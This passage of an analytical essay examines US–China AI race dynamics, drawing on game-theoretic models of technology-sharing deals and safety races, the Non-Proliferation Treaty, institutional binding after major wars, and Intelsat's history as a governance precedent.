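The last condition means that high stakes help make a deal possible, although one might expect them to make states less cooperative. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, no gap works, because a leader that could tolerate second place has little reason to give up technology for certainty. The laggard would then accept a deal even at a gap of one, where it gains 2.5, but the leader would lose 1.2 by keeping the deal, and more at larger gaps.

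The value of ordinary discoveries matters just as much:

| Value of an ordinary discovery (α) | Gaps at which both keep the deal |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 to 5 |
| 0.7 | 2 and 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 1.1 | None |

AI already has large commercial and military uses, which makes it harder to trade technology for restraint. The more valuable each model is before anyone reaches transformative AI, the more the leader loses by sharing it and the more the laggard gains by doing its own research.

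The example's gap depends on how long a period lasts, so it is not a recommendation. Two discoveries would take about five months if a period were a month, which is close to current estimates of the American lead, but five years if a period were a year. Counting in whole discoveries also makes the results jump oddly. When the cost of losing is 2, both states keep the deal at a gap of one. No gap works at a cost of 2.5, yet at a cost of 4 they keep the deal at a gap of two. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the deals at a gap of one may result from counting this way. The more robust finding is that a wider gap makes the laggard more willing to keep the deal and the leader less willing.

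### Why technology can work where cash fails

A leader might prefer to keep all its discoveries and pay the laggard to stay out. Stafford and Trager also model this deal and find that it can fail before it begins.

Suppose a leader pays a laggard not to race, and the laggard would give up racing for good once it was ten discoveries behind. At a gap of ten, the leader can stop paying because the laggard will not race anyway. At a gap of nine, the laggard sees that the payments will end with the leader's next discovery, so it would rather race while it still has some chance. The leader foresees this at a gap of eight and has no reason to pay then either. The same reasoning applies to each smaller gap, so the leader pays nothing even at the start. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and race.

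Under the technology deal, the gap never reaches ten. The laggard is as able to resume the race after 50 instalments as it was at the beginning, so the leader always has the same reason to continue. A technology deal therefore works better than a cash deal when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far away. Quick discoveries would soon widen the gap under a cash deal but don't affect it under a technology deal, and the laggard can expect many instalments if transformative AI is far away.

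Cash deals can hold when discoveries come slowly. Even if the leader is one discovery away from stopping its payments, the laggard may expect that discovery to take so long that the remaining payments are worth having. In some cases only a cash deal works. Cash also has an advantage if something unexpected tempts the laggard back into the race, because by then the laggard is further behind and less likely to try. In other cases, the leader eventually stops paying and a race follows, but it starts later than it would have without the deal.

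The result depends on the leader's freedom to choose the size of the gap. A government that wants its rival to stay able to race gives up hope that its lead will one day make that rival harmless. This is hard for a leader to accept, even if the alternative is a race it would rather avoid.

### When one side can hide its work

In the model so far, each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager then drop this assumption for one state at a time.

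If the laggard can do research in secret, it can try to reach transformative AI first while still taking instalments of technology, which stop it from falling further behind. But it cannot openly use what it finds, so it funds research without getting the everyday benefits, and a failure would expose the research. For some values of the model's inputs, secret research is still worthwhile, and a leader that expects it will refuse to share. For others, the laggard does better by staying honest even though nobody is watching, for example when transformative AI is likely to be many periods away, or when failures are frequent or damaging.

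Stafford and Trager suggest that a little cheating might even help, because a laggard that knows it can continue some minor research may sign an agreement that it would otherwise reject. Large-scale cheating needs staff and equipment, which a rival is more likely to notice. This is less reassuring for AI if a small team with a good idea could make the decisive discovery.

If instead the leader can hide its discoveries, the laggard cannot insist on one instalment for each discovery, but the two states can agree on a fixed timetable, such as one instalment every three periods. The gap will then grow or shrink depending on how many discoveries the leader happens to make. In the main example, the leader makes none in about 22 per cent of three-period stretches. If it makes too few for long enough, the gap closes and it has nothing left to hand over. The laggard cannot tell this from a broken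 promise, so the deal ends. Such deals can still be worth making if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their everyday value is moderate, and each is unlikely to be transformative AI.

These results show that perfect monitoring isn't necessary. They don't cover the harder case in which neither government can see what the other is doing.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

Stafford and Trager use the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as their historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between countries with and without the bomb. The superpowers began revising the text in the second half of 1967, and the United Nations General Assembly approved it in June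 1968. Article IV of the treaty commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

Stafford and Trager interpret this as a case of a middle-sized gap. Several countries were close enough to building a bomb for the superpowers to want a deal with them, while most were far enough from one to prefer help with nuclear energy.

Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a bargain of this kind. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) reviews his argument. In Swango's account, Article IV required little of the United States, which was already giving nuclear help wherever that served its wider interests and continued to do so, even for some states that stayed outside the treaty. American officials were driven to finish the treaty by fear that the bomb would spread out of control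 after China's first nuclear test in 1964.

The recipients may still have treated Article IV as what they got for signing. Swango himself writes that allies and non-aligned states refused to join a discriminatory treaty without getting something in return. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on nuclear diplomacy from 1958 to 1970, likewise concludes that the treaty needed American and Soviet cooperation but that states without the bomb wrote their own preferences into it. So the promise probably helped to win signatures. It is much weaker evidence that the leader shared only because a race would have been worse for it, as the model requires, since the leader might have shared anyway.

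Other things also changed the laggards' choices. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), an American study of early Cold War cooperation, the critical step toward the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a bargain over nuclear sharing in NATO that the superpowers worked out between 1964 and 1966, which denied West Germany its own nuclear force. American allies could also rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, and the superpowers could threaten sanctions. China has no such protector in AI and would be much harder to persuade.

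India's refusal to join the treaty fits the idea that a close laggard will not give up its chance to catch up, but its government did not cite the size of the gap as its reason. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* record Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's view that India needed to keep its nuclear option open with China and Pakistan as neighbors. Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty and wanted the right to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes.

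An article on American policy towards allies gives better support for the lower limit on the gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) summarises the article's finding that offers of help are unlikely to persuade countries with mature nuclear industries, such as Japan and South Korea, to give up the technology for making nuclear fuel. The same offers are more promising for newcomers such as Saudi Arabia and Jordan. The worry that rewards for restraint encourage new programmes also appears in the article.

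### Did civil nuclear help spread the bomb?

Even if the treaty was a trade, it could have been a bad one for the nuclear powers. In 1955 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the next year the United States provided India with 21 tons of heavy water, which such reactors need. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* calls the reactor a turning point in India's weapons ambitions, because its design was ideal for producing plutonium for bombs.

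Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that the problem went well beyond India. He analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civil help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the likelihood. Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb*, found a similar link for transfers of the most sensitive materials and technology.

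The help may not fully account for the link, because a government that feels threatened may seek civil technology when it already wants a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and argues that such programmes create political obstacles to doing so. Both findings can be true, because many countries received some nuclear help without running an energy programme.

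Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, replied that research like Fuhrmann's overlooks what suppliers got in return. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Her case studies show that access to nuclear technology then helped to persuade states to join the NPT, which gave them more to lose if they later decided to build a bomb. Stafford and Trager point out that Fuhrmann's own statistics also show that treaty members were less likely to start weapons programmes.

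Timing alone doesn't show how much the offer of technology achieved. O'Mahoney (2020) notes that Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified the treaty within about two years of the Indian test, and finds that the test prompted the treaty's supporters in the United States to act. American pressure, as well as the new conditions on supply, may have persuaded the three countries to ratify.

Together, the studies support conditional over unconditional sharing. India got its reactor almost two decades before suppliers imposed the stricter conditions. A leader that releases technology before asking for restraint would repeat that mistake.

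A leader can also impose conditions more easily when the recipient can't get the technology elsewhere. In the 1970s, West Germany and France won export contracts over American competitors by offering sensitive technology and looser safeguards. CNAS, an American think tank, concluded in June 2026 that the United States is losing its ability to use civil nuclear sales and assistance against proliferation. In AI, the laggard may be able to get an older discovery from open publications or another country's companies, in which case the leader can sell only what nobody else will supply.

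The nuclear case also differs from the model in the leader's motive for sharing, which matters for the middle-gap result. In the model, the leader shares partly because it fears losing the race to transformative AI, and all sharing stops when someone gets there. Stafford and Trager treat the nuclear case as a simpler version of the same situation, but the nuclear powers already had the bomb when they negotiated the treaty, so they could no longer lose that race. They wanted to prevent further nuclear states, and that motive doesn't shrink in the same way as a leader pulls ahead. The NPT therefore supports the claim that states will trade technology for restraint, but it provides little evidence about how large a gap the trade requires.

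### What the model leaves out

The leader in this model fully controls what the laggard learns, whereas Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* includes diffusion. Diffusion would make the instalments less valuable, since the laggard would soon have learned some of their contents anyway. It would also give a distant laggard a better chance of catching up, which could make the leader willing to deal at a wider gap. Without a combined model, it is hard to say which effect is stronger.

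Stafford and Trager may also overstate how safe borrowed technology is. A tested design can still fail when used by people who did not develop it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the laggard's risk depends on its own safety knowledge. If borrowed discoveries caused failures, a deal would prevent less harm, and a leader that was very far ahead would have less reason to share. The draft also does not let states spend more on safety or choose a slower pace. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines those choices.

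The model also omits war, sabotage, third countries and companies. A leader that could easily sabotage the laggard might do so at a gap where the model predicts sharing. A third state could stay out of the deal, do its own research and win the race while the laggard kept its promise.

The model assumes that the end of the race never looks any closer, which may be its most important assumption for AI. In the main example, each new discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI, and the deal lasts 25 periods on average. If the chance is 20 per cent, the laggard refuses a deal at a gap of two, and only a gap of three works. At 30 per cent, the leader will share only if the gap is three or less, and the laggard will hold back only if it is five or more, so no deal is possible. A deal that suits both governments at first could therefore fail as transformative AI gets closer, even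 if the gap between them stays the same.

Greater fear of losing has a similar effect on the laggard. If the loss from finishing second doubles from 4 to 8, the workable gap again moves from two to three. The deal guarantees the leader's victory but does not limit what the leader does with it. In the main example, the laggard expects to end up 2.4 worse off even if both sides keep every promise, excluding what it earns from discoveries it already has. It accepts only because a race would leave it 4.7 worse off. A leader that could credibly promise to treat the loser well could offer more than old discoveries, but the laggard would have to rely on that promise after losing the means to enforce it.

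## Whether a narrower gap makes a race safer or more dangerous

*The IAEA Solution* assumes that a state's research is equally risky however close the race is. But real developers choose how carefully to work, and a close rival may change that choice. If a leader shares know-how and both states then take less care, the leader has lost part of its lead and the race has become more dangerous.

A narrower gap can make a race more dangerous by leaving the leader less time for testing and safety research, which is one reason Anthropic wants a longer American lead. But it can also make the race safer, because a laggard that sees no careful way to win may take shortcuts, and it needs more of them the further it falls behind.

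### Why close rivals cut safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of the first view in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each competitor starts with some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a competitor down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A competitor gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e stands for enmity, and at e = 1 a competitor finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

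When two competitors know each other's capability, the result is

winner's safety = gap / e

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and e is 0.8. The leader would like to be perfectly safe, but then the laggard could overtake it by being less careful. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to 0.25. To win, the laggard would now have to cut its safety to just under 0.05, so winning would be worth just under 0.05. Losing is worth 0.2 × 0.25, which is also 0.05, so the laggard has no reason to try. The leader wins, with a 75 per cent chance of disaster.

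| Gap | Chance of disaster if e is 0.8 | Chance of disaster if e is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

In this model, sharing know-how with the laggard makes the race more dangerous if it leaves the gap smaller than e. If the gap is already smaller than e, a transfer that halves the gap must also halve e to keep the risk the same.

Sharing benefits works better, because it makes losing less bad without narrowing the gap. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the model to study a promise by AI companies to donate part of any enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to two states. If the winner had to give the loser a quarter of the prize, then with e at 0.8 a safe victory would be worth 0.8 and a safe defeat 0.4. Losing would be half as good as winning instead of a fifth as good,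 and at a gap of 0.2 the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 60 per cent. But the loser would have to trust the winner to share. Bova and colleagues concede that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, and a state with transformative AI would have even less to fear from a court.

### When a laggard gambles

In Armstrong's model, the laggard never gambles, because the leader always stays just far enough ahead to make gambling pointless. Stafford and colleagues study when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safer. In their model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, summarize 2021 work by Stafford and others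 as finding that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. This is likely because a bitter enemy has little to lose by gambling, while a milder rival would rather come second than risk a disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues change a different part of Armstrong's model. In their version, the state with the higher score is likely, but not certain, to win. They use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly a higher score affects the chance of winning. If decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot, and a state gains little by sacrificing safety for a slightly better score.

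The table gives the chance of disaster for two very hostile states (e = 0.9) that know each other's capability. The figures come from solving the equations in the article. Each row has a different level of decisiveness, described by how often a state wins when its score is 0.2 higher than its rival's.

| How often a score lead of 0.2 wins | No gap | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
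| 60% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 73% | 56% | 53% | 41% | 10% |
| 88% | 78% | 73% | 53% | 9% |
| Always | 100% | 78% | 44% | 0% |

A wider gap is safer in the lower three rows but more dangerous in the first. In the first row, level states are both fully careful because cutting corners would hardly improve their chances. A state that is 0.5 behind lowers its safety to about 0.85 while the leader stays fully careful, so all the danger comes from the laggard. Both common views can therefore be right, but in this example the desperate laggard adds only a few percentage points of risk, whereas a close and decisive race is extremely dangerous.

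Decisiveness probably rises as a technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take and was spending heavily to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the decision to hold the first test in 1945 despite Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. The decision is weaker evidence of recklessness, because Teller's colleagues had by then calculated that ignition was very unlikely.

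### Finding out how close the race is

A government may not know the size of the gap. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that knows only its own capability takes more care if it is strong, since it is probably ahead, and more risks if it is weak. Learning the rival's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous, because states that turn out to be far apart compete less, while those that turn out to be close cut safety. In the article's main example, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous on average only if a score lead of 0.2 wins at least about 77 per cent of the time.

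In the 1950s the United States misjudged the gap in its missile race with the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet Union did have a real, narrow lead in satellites, which it revealed by launching the first one in 1957, and the United States sped up its satellite programme too. Both cases are good evidence that fear of a rival makes states hurry. They are much poorer evidence about safety, since a state can build more missiles faster without building them carelessly.

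In the races discussed so far, only the winner's carelessness could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous, which is closer to the situation with AI. In the simplest version, where neither state knows how capable either one is, both states' safety falls by 45 per cent at e = 0.9 when the loser's work accounts for half of the danger. This is because each state's care now prevents only part of the possible harm but slows the state down just as much.

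### Racing ahead and then waiting

In Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms develop a technology and can change their speed at any time. The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle. It rises steadily as that knowledge improves, but a firm developing at full speed advances faster. A disaster can happen at any moment while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and only then, and it would end both firms' profits. If that firm pauses, the danger lasts until safety knowledge catches up with its existing technology.

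Fudenberg and Koh look for a pattern of behaviour that neither firm would want to abandon. In one such pattern, the firm behind develops at full speed until it draws level. The leader races to its preferred distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. If the danger grows gradually above the threshold, the leader may benefit from racing briefly before it pauses. If the danger is the same at any distance above the threshold, the leader pauses at once or never. Once the firms are level, they wait for safety knowledge if it is close behind and then advance with it. If it is too far behind, they race because the losses from waiting would be too great.

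Whether this can work depends on how dangerous it is to exceed the threshold. Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent. Suppose also that the threshold rises at half that speed and that the danger above it is constant.

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | The firms cannot keep pacing together |
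| 5% to 10% | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | They can pace together, and racing whatever happens no longer makes sense |

The limits follow from what a firm gives up by slowing down. When both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 10 per cent a year. If both slow down, each gives up half of that, or 5 per cent. A firm that slows down alone gives up half of its own 20 per cent, or 10 per cent. If the risk is above 10 per cent, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even if the rival never does.

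In the middle range, a very small disadvantage from slowing down can keep a race going. In one of the article's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races ends up only about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced too, but that is enough to make it race. Both firms would have been better off if they had both slowed down.

Level firms can slow down together, so a narrow gap is not dangerous in itself here. If full-speed development lowered the rival's profits by 15 per cent instead of 10, the firms would gain less by racing together and, unexpectedly, could slow down together at risks as low as 2.5 per cent a year. But the upper limit would stay at 10 per cent, so the greater harm would not make a firm more willing to slow down alone.

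Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can keep new technology secret before deploying it, because a firm can speed up in secret and gain a lead before its rival responds. In the example above, if firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year, a risk of 5.5 per cent is enough to sustain pacing only if the secrecy lasts about a year or less. At a risk of 7 per cent, the limit is almost five years. Above 10 per cent, pacing can be sustained however long the secrecy lasts.

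Those limits are probably too generous for governments. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they model firms that profit from a technology only once they deploy it. A state could use a secret AI model straight away for cyberattacks or further research, so cheating would benefit it much sooner.

### When nobody can get ahead

Competitors can race dangerously even if none of them has a lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three identical AI laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. All would suffer from a catastrophe, but each hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving first. When they race, they cover the same stretch of development as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, also in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule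 that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

Decisiveness also matters a great deal. If each month of head start counted half as much towards the prize, the laboratories would take about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 per cent. If it counted twice as much, they would take under 15 months and the chance would rise to 81 per cent.

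Gan includes no foreign rivals, yet the three laboratories, all in the same country, still race each other. A longer American lead over China would therefore add little safety if American companies used the extra time to race each other. To use the lead for safety, the government would have to restrain its own companies as well.

Gan then supposes that every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings about capability. No laboratory can get ahead, so speed no longer helps it win, and each one's research advances a shared frontier whose danger falls on all of them. The laboratories slow to the pace of the common rule. This result depends on continuous sharing. A single transfer would bring two states level but leave each free to pull ahead again, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong's model. Delayed or partial publication would also restore some of the reward for speed.

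The leader has the least reason to publish its work openly. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models developers who care about their position relative to their best competitor. A developer that releases its work gains from outside improvements and a better reputation, but its rivals learn from the release. With two competitors, a developer publishes only if it gains more than the other does. If a laggard's release moves the laggard forward by 5 units and the leader by 2, the laggard gains 3 units on the leader. If the leader's release moved the leader forward by 5 and the laggard by 15, the leader would lose 10 units of its lead. The model is consistent with the many open releases from Chinese laboratories, though the paper doesn't test it on data. The model also has no measure of safety, so even if it explains why a laggard publishes, it doesn't show that the race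 becomes safer.

### What happened when people played the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the idea of the desperate laggard on people recruited online, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Each participant played a company competing with one other and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company further ahead at the end won a prize. The larger a winner's share of unsafe choices, the more likely it was to lose everything it had earned, up to a maximum probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

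The results didn't support the main predictions that the two researchers had registered in advance. Participants were no safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The finding in the title came from a later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. At one step behind, a player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would choose it about 57 per cent of the time.

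This result is fragile. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. After rounds in which both players had been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. Players also got ahead partly by choosing unsafe development, so it is hard to separate the effect of their position from their existing tendency to make unsafe choices.

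The rival's last move predicted unsafe choices much better than the size of the gap did. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development more than doubled if the rival had just chosen it. A government worried about safety might therefore learn more from how carefully its rival is working than from the size of the gap.

Even a solid result would be hard to apply to states. The players were individuals competing for small sums, and an accident hurt only the player who caused it. In a race that could end in catastrophe for both countries, the country behind might be more careful because it would also suffer, or less careful because some of the harm would fall on its rival.

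### Should level rivals race less?

According to one argument, a leader that helps its rival catch up removes the main reason for either of them to hurry. If the two match each other's speed, racing puts both in more danger without putting either ahead. Neither can count on finishing first and alone, as a clear leader might hope to. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that level firms can pace themselves together without outside enforcement gives this argument some support.

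However, a little extra effort is most likely to change the winner when the rivals are level, which is why Harris and Vickers's racing firms try harder as the gap narrows. Pacing between level firms works only because each can see when the other speeds up and can respond before falling far behind. The two governments can't yet do this with each other's unreleased models, so for frontier AI today, the objection seems stronger than the argument.

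Level rivals have the most to gain from an agreement to slow down, but they are the least able to slow down without one. A leader seven months ahead can delay a model by a month for more testing and still be first, while a level rival that did the same might lose. Li Gan's earlier game between two governments suggests that, even with an agreement, a smaller lead leaves less time to respond to cheating.

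### Sharing only safety knowledge

A leader could try to make its rival's work safer without narrowing the gap, by sharing test methods, accident reports or techniques for controlling models. Extending Armstrong's model suggests that sharing such methods can be more dangerous than keeping them secret. Suppose the leader finds methods that halve the speed it loses for each unit of safety. With a gap of 0.2 and e at 0.8, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent without the methods, 50 per cent if the leader shares them and 33 per cent if it keeps them to itself. Sharing lets the laggard win more safely, which makes winning more attractive to it, so the leader has to give up some safety to stay ahead.

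In that calculation, though, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. If the laggard's own programme is also dangerous, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, sharing the methods makes that programme safer too. Sharing is then more likely to help, especially if the laggard is capable and running large experiments of its own.

Developers may also respond to a safety improvement by working faster, which offsets part of it. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the laboratories kept their pace. They speed up in response, which cancels about a quarter of the gain and leaves the chance at 66 per cent. The larger practical difficulty is that some safety methods also improve capability. Techniques that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it more useful, so the leader would have to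 choose carefully what to share.

### What this means for the United States and China

Whether a narrower gap makes a race more dangerous depends most on how decisive the race is. A lead of several months has not yet given the United States lasting power over China, which suggests that today's race is not very decisive. It could become more decisive if AI starts to speed up its own development. In most of these models, hostility makes a close race more dangerous, and a believable promise to treat the loser well would reduce the danger without giving away any know-how.

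The shared danger restrains both governments only if both believe in it. A leader that thinks the risk is high might slow down alone, as in the last row of Fudenberg and Koh's case, but a laggard that thinks the risk is low will keep going. Sharing evidence about accidents is therefore useful even if it contains no technical solution. Sharing evidence about the size of the gap helps less reliably, because it may slow a race between states that are far apart and speed up one between states that are close.

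A leader also can't take back know-how once it has shared it. A transfer might do little harm while a few months' advantage matters little, yet leave the two states almost level when the race becomes decisive. The leader therefore has to judge the transfer by how dangerous a close race would be at the end.

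## Binding the leader and the laggard through institutions

A state that expects to lose its lead can trade part of that lead now for rules that will still protect the state later. Expected decline can push a state towards war or towards this kind of bargain, which political scientists call institutional binding. A strong state and weaker states both accept rules and joint bodies that limit the strong state's later freedom of action.

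### How a leader can gain by limiting itself

The best-known account is Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001), which is about what states do with the power they gain by winning a major war. The winner can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or build institutions that they are willing to join. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so the winner has to reassure them by accepting limits on how it uses its power. In return, they commit to an order that suits the winner and remain committed to it after the winner has grown weaker.

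The winner makes this trade because it doesn't expect to stay so strong. In *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), where Jervis, Nau and Schweller debated the book, Nau quoted Ikenberry's description of a leading state "sitting on a declining power base". Institutions let such a state keep benefits that it could no longer get by its own strength.

Extending the earlier bargaining example to two periods shows how both sides can gain. In each period the states divide a prize worth 100, and competing for it lowers each state's payoff by 10. If they compete, the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning in the first period and a 50 per cent chance in the second.

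| | Leader now | Leader later | Laggard now | Laggard later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete both times | 70 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| They fix a 60–40 division | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The leader gives up 10 now to gain 20 later, which is worthwhile if it values the second period more than half as much as the first. Ikenberry asks why weaker states wouldn't wait for the leader to decline to get better terms. In this example, the laggard would lose 30 now by waiting and gain nothing later. A greedier leader might insist on 70 in both periods. The laggard would still gain overall, but it could get 10 more in the second period by leaving, so the agreement would last only if leaving also made it lose more than 10.

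The weaker states also need a reason to believe the leader. Ikenberry thinks democracies are easier to believe because other governments can follow their debates and make their own views heard, so a change of course is less likely to surprise them. Voting rules help if they stop the leader from deciding everything alone. The leader, too, must have a lot to lose by leaving. Glaser (2019), who rejects much of Ikenberry's theory, agrees that alliances and trade organisations are so hard to build that a state cannot quickly replace one it has left.

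### The settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945

Ikenberry uses two conditions to explain why some winners bound themselves more than others. A wide gap in power lets the leader offer more and makes the weaker states more eager for protection. Democratic governments make both sides' promises easier to believe.

Britain was the leading power after the Napoleonic Wars, but its lead was smaller than America's in 1945, and most of the governments it dealt with were not democratic. A proposal for a general guarantee of security failed because these governments could not make binding commitments. Russia's foreign policy, for example, depended on the eccentric personal views of Tsar Alexander.

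In 1919 the main Western powers were democracies, and European leaders wanted an American commitment to their security. Ikenberry believes a deal was within reach. He blames its failure on President Wilson's stubbornly held ideas about international law, poor use of American power, and conflicts among the allies.

After 1945 the United States was far stronger than its exhausted allies, and most of the states that mattered to the postwar settlement were democracies or became democracies under occupation. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods institutions for money and lending, NATO and a security treaty with Japan.

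These cases support the theory only modestly. Both conditions were at their most favourable in 1945, so it is hard to tell which mattered more, and the failure of 1919 was largely due to one man's personality. Nau also pointed out that, by Ikenberry's own account, power and the type of government decide whether binding institutions appear. If so, the prospects for such institutions between the United States and China are poor, since China is not a democracy and is much closer to the United States in power than Western Europe was in 1945.

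### Did the institutions restrain the United States?

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praised the book but doubted that institutions had restrained the United States. He argued that they "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". The United States can use an institution it controls to bind others without being bound itself, and an institution it doesn't control is too weak to stop it. He thought that the allies trusted the United States because it had little history of imperial conquest, and that the institutions lasted because the democracies were already at peace with each other.

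Jervis conceded that an institution cannot stop a powerful state that has decided to break the rules. But he thought institutions gradually change what states want and what they can do. West Germany never built nuclear weapons, partly because NATO met many of its needs for security and status. Schweller answered that this kind of influence is very hard to disprove, and proposed a test. If Jervis was right, states should break with the institutions less often over time, even as the leading state declines.

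Events since then give Schweller some support, at least about the leader. By 2019, as China's rise was shifting the balance of power, President Trump was attacking American allies and challenging the international trading system. The institutions may have had an effect before then, but they evidently did not deter an American president from turning against them.

Glaser's main objection matters more for a deal with a rival. The post-1945 order bound allies to each other, but the Soviet Union belonged to neither NATO nor the Western trading system. The order therefore provides little evidence about whether binding can work between a leader and its main competitor. Glaser also argues that a powerful state cannot effectively bind itself when the stakes are high enough, and few stakes would be higher than control of transformative AI.

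Ikenberry does claim that the institutions reassured the Soviet Union even though it was outside them. Soviet leaders put up little resistance to a united Germany in NATO, he argues, because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. If he is right, limits that the leader has accepted in its dealings with other states can reassure a declining rival. A rising rival would have to accept limits on itself, which is a much larger concession. China did join the World Trade Organization, an important part of the order, but Glaser calls the political results disappointing.

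### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer comparison to AI because it concerned a single technology in which the United States was far ahead. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes Intelsat's history in detail.

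The United States could have built the network alone. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with some government-appointed directors. Comsat easily raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any international agreement existed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology.

But the American government wanted to beat the Soviet Union in the competition for influence in poorer countries, and simply imposing a system would have undermined that goal. It also needed other countries to host ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. And it wanted to forestall the telephone company AT&T, whose planned network would mainly have carried traffic between rich countries.

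In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim Intelsat agreements. Members paid for the satellites in proportion to their expected use and had votes in the same proportion. They also got free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Planners estimated use from international telephone traffic but also counted long domestic calls, which raised the American share because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

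The United States must have started with close to 61 per cent of the votes, not the 60.1 per cent that Forethought gives. New members could receive at most 17 per cent of the votes, which the founders gave up in proportion to their shares. That would have reduced a 60.1 per cent share to as little as 49.9 per cent, but the United States was sure to keep 50.5 per cent.

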